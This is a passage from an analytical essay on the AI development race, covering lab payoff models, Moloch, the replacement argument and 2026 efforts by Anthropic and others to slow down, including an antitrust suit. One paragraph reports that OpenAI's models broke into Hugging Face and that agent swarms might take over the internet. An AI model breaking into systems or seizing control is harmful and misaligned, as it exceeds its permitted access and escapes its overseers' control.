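| Careful | Fast | 18.5% | −9 | −27.5 |
| Fast | Fast | 20% | 20 | 0 |

If a disaster lowers a lab's payoff by 100, Lab A does better by being fast whether Lab B is fast (20 rather than −9) or not (53.5 rather than 42.5). The same is true for Lab B, so both are fast and get 20, when they could each have had 42.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises do not solve it, because each lab gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own.

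If a disaster means a loss of 200, a lab that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too. But a careful lab loses so much if its rival rushes that it should take the risk only if it is at least 92 percent sure the rival will be careful. An agreement with inspections could work here without punishment for cheating, because neither lab wants to cheat if it trusts the other to be careful.

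Developers who think a disaster would kill them, their families and everyone else ought to set *L* far above the value of the prize. If they do, they are in the second situation, and their problem is much easier to solve than they often suggest. But hostility between labs can return them to the first situation. With *L* at 200, a lab that counts its rival's success as a loss of 7 will be fast even when it knows the other is careful.

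*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why fear of disaster may restrain competitors so little. A catastrophe that harms winner and loser equally cancels out when each competitor compares winning with losing. In the invented example it cancels only partly, but the effect is still strong. Once Lab B is fast, Lab A's choice changes the chance of disaster by only 1.5 percentage points, so *L* would have to exceed about 2,000 before Lab A would be careful on its own.

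The table leaves out outsiders' losses. Suppose outsiders would lose 10,000 in a disaster. When both labs switch from careful to fast, outsiders' expected loss rises from 500 to 2,000, but the table's payoffs don't include this increase. A full account would also include what outsiders gain from an AI that works, which the labs ignore too. Even if the labs agree to be careful and keep the agreement, the public still faces a 5 percent chance of disaster that it never consented to.

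### Moloch

In July 2014, about three months before Musk spoke at MIT, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named this kind of trap after a demon in his essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Moloch is the god of child sacrifice in the Hebrew Bible, and Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. He asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it, and borrows Ginsberg's answer, "Moloch".

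Alexander describes what he calls multipolar traps. Competitors all want more of one thing, and one of them finds that it can get ahead by giving up something else that everybody values. The others must then give it up too or fall behind. They end up in the same relative positions, and all of them have lost what they gave up. Alexander's examples include overfishing, arms races and governments that cut taxes to attract business. Labs racing to build advanced AI give up care in the same way.

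Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold these traps back, and that technology weakens all three. For example, a lab with plenty of money can take some precautions, and a chip shortage slows everybody down, but neither protection is likely to last.

Musk's demon is the AI, which escapes from the people who summoned it, whereas Moloch is the competition between those people, which would exist even if every machine did as it was told. Alexander does not believe Moloch is a real being, and *Notes From Moloch* quotes his explanation that personifying the system in this way "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent". Calling AI development a pact with Moloch therefore leaves the developers without a second party to the contract, because a system cannot state terms, refuse an order or produce a signed deed as Mephistopheles can.

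Alexander's image of Moloch explains why decent people might do something terrible together. It can also become an excuse, because a company that blames Moloch holds no one responsible. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are entirely selfish. It claims that the outcome would change if they were only 95 percent selfish.

The invented example partly supports this. When *L* is 100, being fast is always the better choice. But if each lab gives outsiders' losses 5 percent of the weight it gives its own, and outsiders would lose 10,000, each lab counts an additional loss of 500 from a disaster. Care then becomes the better choice once a lab is only about 28 percent sure that its rival is careful. Slight concern for outsiders makes this much difference because there are so many of them, but it still does not make care worthwhile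 against a rival that is certain to be fast.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race could produce terrible results but denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what companies find profitable. He also points out that Anthropic is winning the race, though its chief executive deplores it. In the table, the prize as well as the rival pushes each lab to hurry, and both labs would always be careful if the prize were worth nothing.

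### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Companies that fear the race and stay in it usually rely on the replacement argument, that someone else would build the technology if they didn't. Hinton called this the normal excuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He observed that most people are reluctant to take it very seriously, but that it is extremely hard to challenge, especially for anyone who judges actions mainly by the difference they make.

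Glover distinguishes several claims that people confuse. Some harms happen only once enough people contribute, so one more contribution may do nothing. Other harms build up from amounts too small to notice. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) lists his example of the second kind among its key points. A hundred bandits raid a village at lunchtime. If each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each instead takes a single bean from every plate, no villager can feel the loss of one bean, so every bandit can say that he made no difference, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm.

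A frontier developer is in a weaker position than the bandits, because it contributes much more than one bean. Only a handful of companies lead the field, and each says its own decisions matter a great deal.

A company can also make the replacement argument by claiming that AI is more likely to go well if it builds the technology than if a rival does. A LessWrong reader gave illustrative numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and only 60 percent when a rival does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

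That is correct if the rivals behave the same way whether or not Anthropic competes. Suppose the risk is 20 percent if Anthropic wins and 40 percent if a rival wins, and Anthropic has a one in three chance of winning. If it stays out, the risk is 40 percent. If it competes and the rivals do not react, the risk is (1/3 × 20) + (2/3 × 40), or about 33 percent. But if its presence makes them hurry and raises their risk to 50 percent, the total is back to 40. Any further haste makes the world more dangerous than if Anthropic had stayed out, even though it is the safest company in the race. With a one in four chance of winning, adding just under 7 percentage points to its rivals' risk would be enough to cancel the benefit.

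Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason to expect the opposite effect. He says Anthropic aims to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its precautions, rather than to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, Anthropic could reduce the risk even if it loses the race.

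He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore gets others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which is a poor trade if even the best practices are inadequate. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Musk's account of how his effort to counter Google led to OpenAI and then Anthropic is one piece of evidence that new competitors speed up AI development.

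### How much of the race is a choice?

The researcher Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people concerned about AI had given up on restraint too quickly. She pointed to valuable technologies that societies have held back, such as human cloning, and to biologists' agreement to suspend some early recombinant DNA experiments. She also questioned whether AI was an arms race at all. In an ordinary arms race, falling behind is the worst result. But if whoever builds the machine first is likely to die with everyone else, a country that believed this would have no reason to hurry.

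*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related case about countries. It disputes the claim that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner gets, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race, so a government that announces a race can create the opponent it feared. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a low risk of disaster sustains perpetual racing and a high risk rules it out, which also fits Grace's point.

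Whether this helps in practice depends on what the competitors believe. They may keep racing despite a high risk if they think it is low or fear defeat more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Grace's examples are also easier cases than AI, because human cloning was never likely to bring trillions of dollars or a military advantage. They show that people can hold back a technology they agree is dangerous, but not that they will do so under this much pressure.

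### Trying to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, but that models in 2023, when Musk signed the call for a pause, had been too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

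Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. The limits on progress required everyone to take part, and he thought some of the necessary discussions would require the government to waive antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less.

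Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each company was helplessly following the others. If they all want to go slower, they are at least close to the case where trust would be enough. But agreeing in public is easy, and a company that planned to go fast would also want its rivals to be careful.

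Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs say that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and cite his remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Altman had said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, and OpenAI's policy chief had confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind was already several weeks old.

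The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. If they are right about the law, a company may withdraw alone and lose ground to its rivals, but it risks paying triple damages if it arranges for them all to withdraw together. The Faust book's pact similarly forbids Faustus to let anyone talk him out of it, but the devil wrote that clause for his own benefit, whereas antitrust law exists to protect customers.

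That protection matters. A private agreement might suit the companies better than the public, as it does in the invented example, and could also shut out new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid the problem. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for such a law, but President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

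Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. In his November essay, Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic would also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

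Anthropic delayed one training run by 14 days while its other research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. If the company kept up the 14-day wait for as long as AI was accelerating, then by the same model it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei also wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months.

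Those figures measure only when capabilities arrive. Six weeks of work on security and alignment could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on LessWrong asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for the later stages of training anyway.

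The delay is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals leave a company no choice. If it was a real sacrifice, Anthropic has shown that a leading company can slow down without its rivals' agreement and remain a leading company. If Anthropic lost only a few days of progress, it has not yet tested how much more it could slow down.

Amodei does not want to go much further alone. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely. This exit clause is real but weak, because it depends on whether safe AI is possible at all, not on whether Anthropic knows how to build it. Anthropic can therefore continue even though, as Hubinger admits, it has no plan yet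 for aligning superintelligence.

Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead. If he is right, no American company or group of companies can withdraw effectively without an international agreement, and their complaint that they have no choice becomes much stronger.

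### Three verdicts on the pact

A sceptic could conclude that the pact image fails, because the labs are in danger for lack of a contract, whereas Faust is in danger because he signed one. In the invented example with *L* at 100, both labs would gladly sign a binding agreement to be careful, since each would be 22.5 better off. This view explains why replacing one reckless executive might achieve little, and why companies that keep building can sincerely ask governments to slow them down. But it overlooks that the competitors want the prize and chose to start racing for it.

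The image of a pact might instead fit each company separately. A frontier developer knows the danger, accepts it and expects wealth and influence in return. Of the five questions about a bargain, only the one about withdrawal looks very different in a race. Faustus could save his soul by refusing the deed, but a lab whose rival is already fast can reduce the chance of disaster only from 20 percent to 18.5 percent by being careful, and it gives up 29 points of payoff to do so. Calling its haste a Faustian bargain exaggerates how much of the danger it could prevent. The charge is fairer when rivals are likely to follow the lab's example, so it applies more to the leader than to a company far behind.

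A pact better describes the decision to enter the race, because no competitor forces a founder to join. Suppose that only one lab exists and that everyone loses 100 in a disaster. The lab gets 90 on average by being careful and 60 by being fast, so it is careful, and the chance of disaster is 5 percent. Someone who could found a second lab but stays out gets −5, since they share the risk but not the prize. If they found the lab, competition will make both labs fast, and each will get 20. The founder gains 25, the first lab loses 70, and everyone else faces a 20 percent chance of disaster instead of 5 percent.

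This verdict depends on the first lab being careful when it is alone. If it would have moved fast anyway, the chance of disaster is 20 percent with or without a second lab, and the replacement argument succeeds. That is roughly what Musk believed about Google in 2015, and nobody can find out how Google would have behaved without OpenAI. A founder who relies on this defence needs good evidence that the existing developers are reckless and a reason to think that a new rival will not make them more reckless.

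Founders also learn more about the terms over time. In 2015 the idea that a safety-minded laboratory might speed up the race was a guess. By the time Musk started xAI in 2023, he had watched one company founded as a counterweight become a leader in the race. Companies also decide again whether to take part each time they start training a more powerful model. Amodei writes that he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" long before he founded Anthropic. He could still change his answer, but he would now have to persuade shareholders too.
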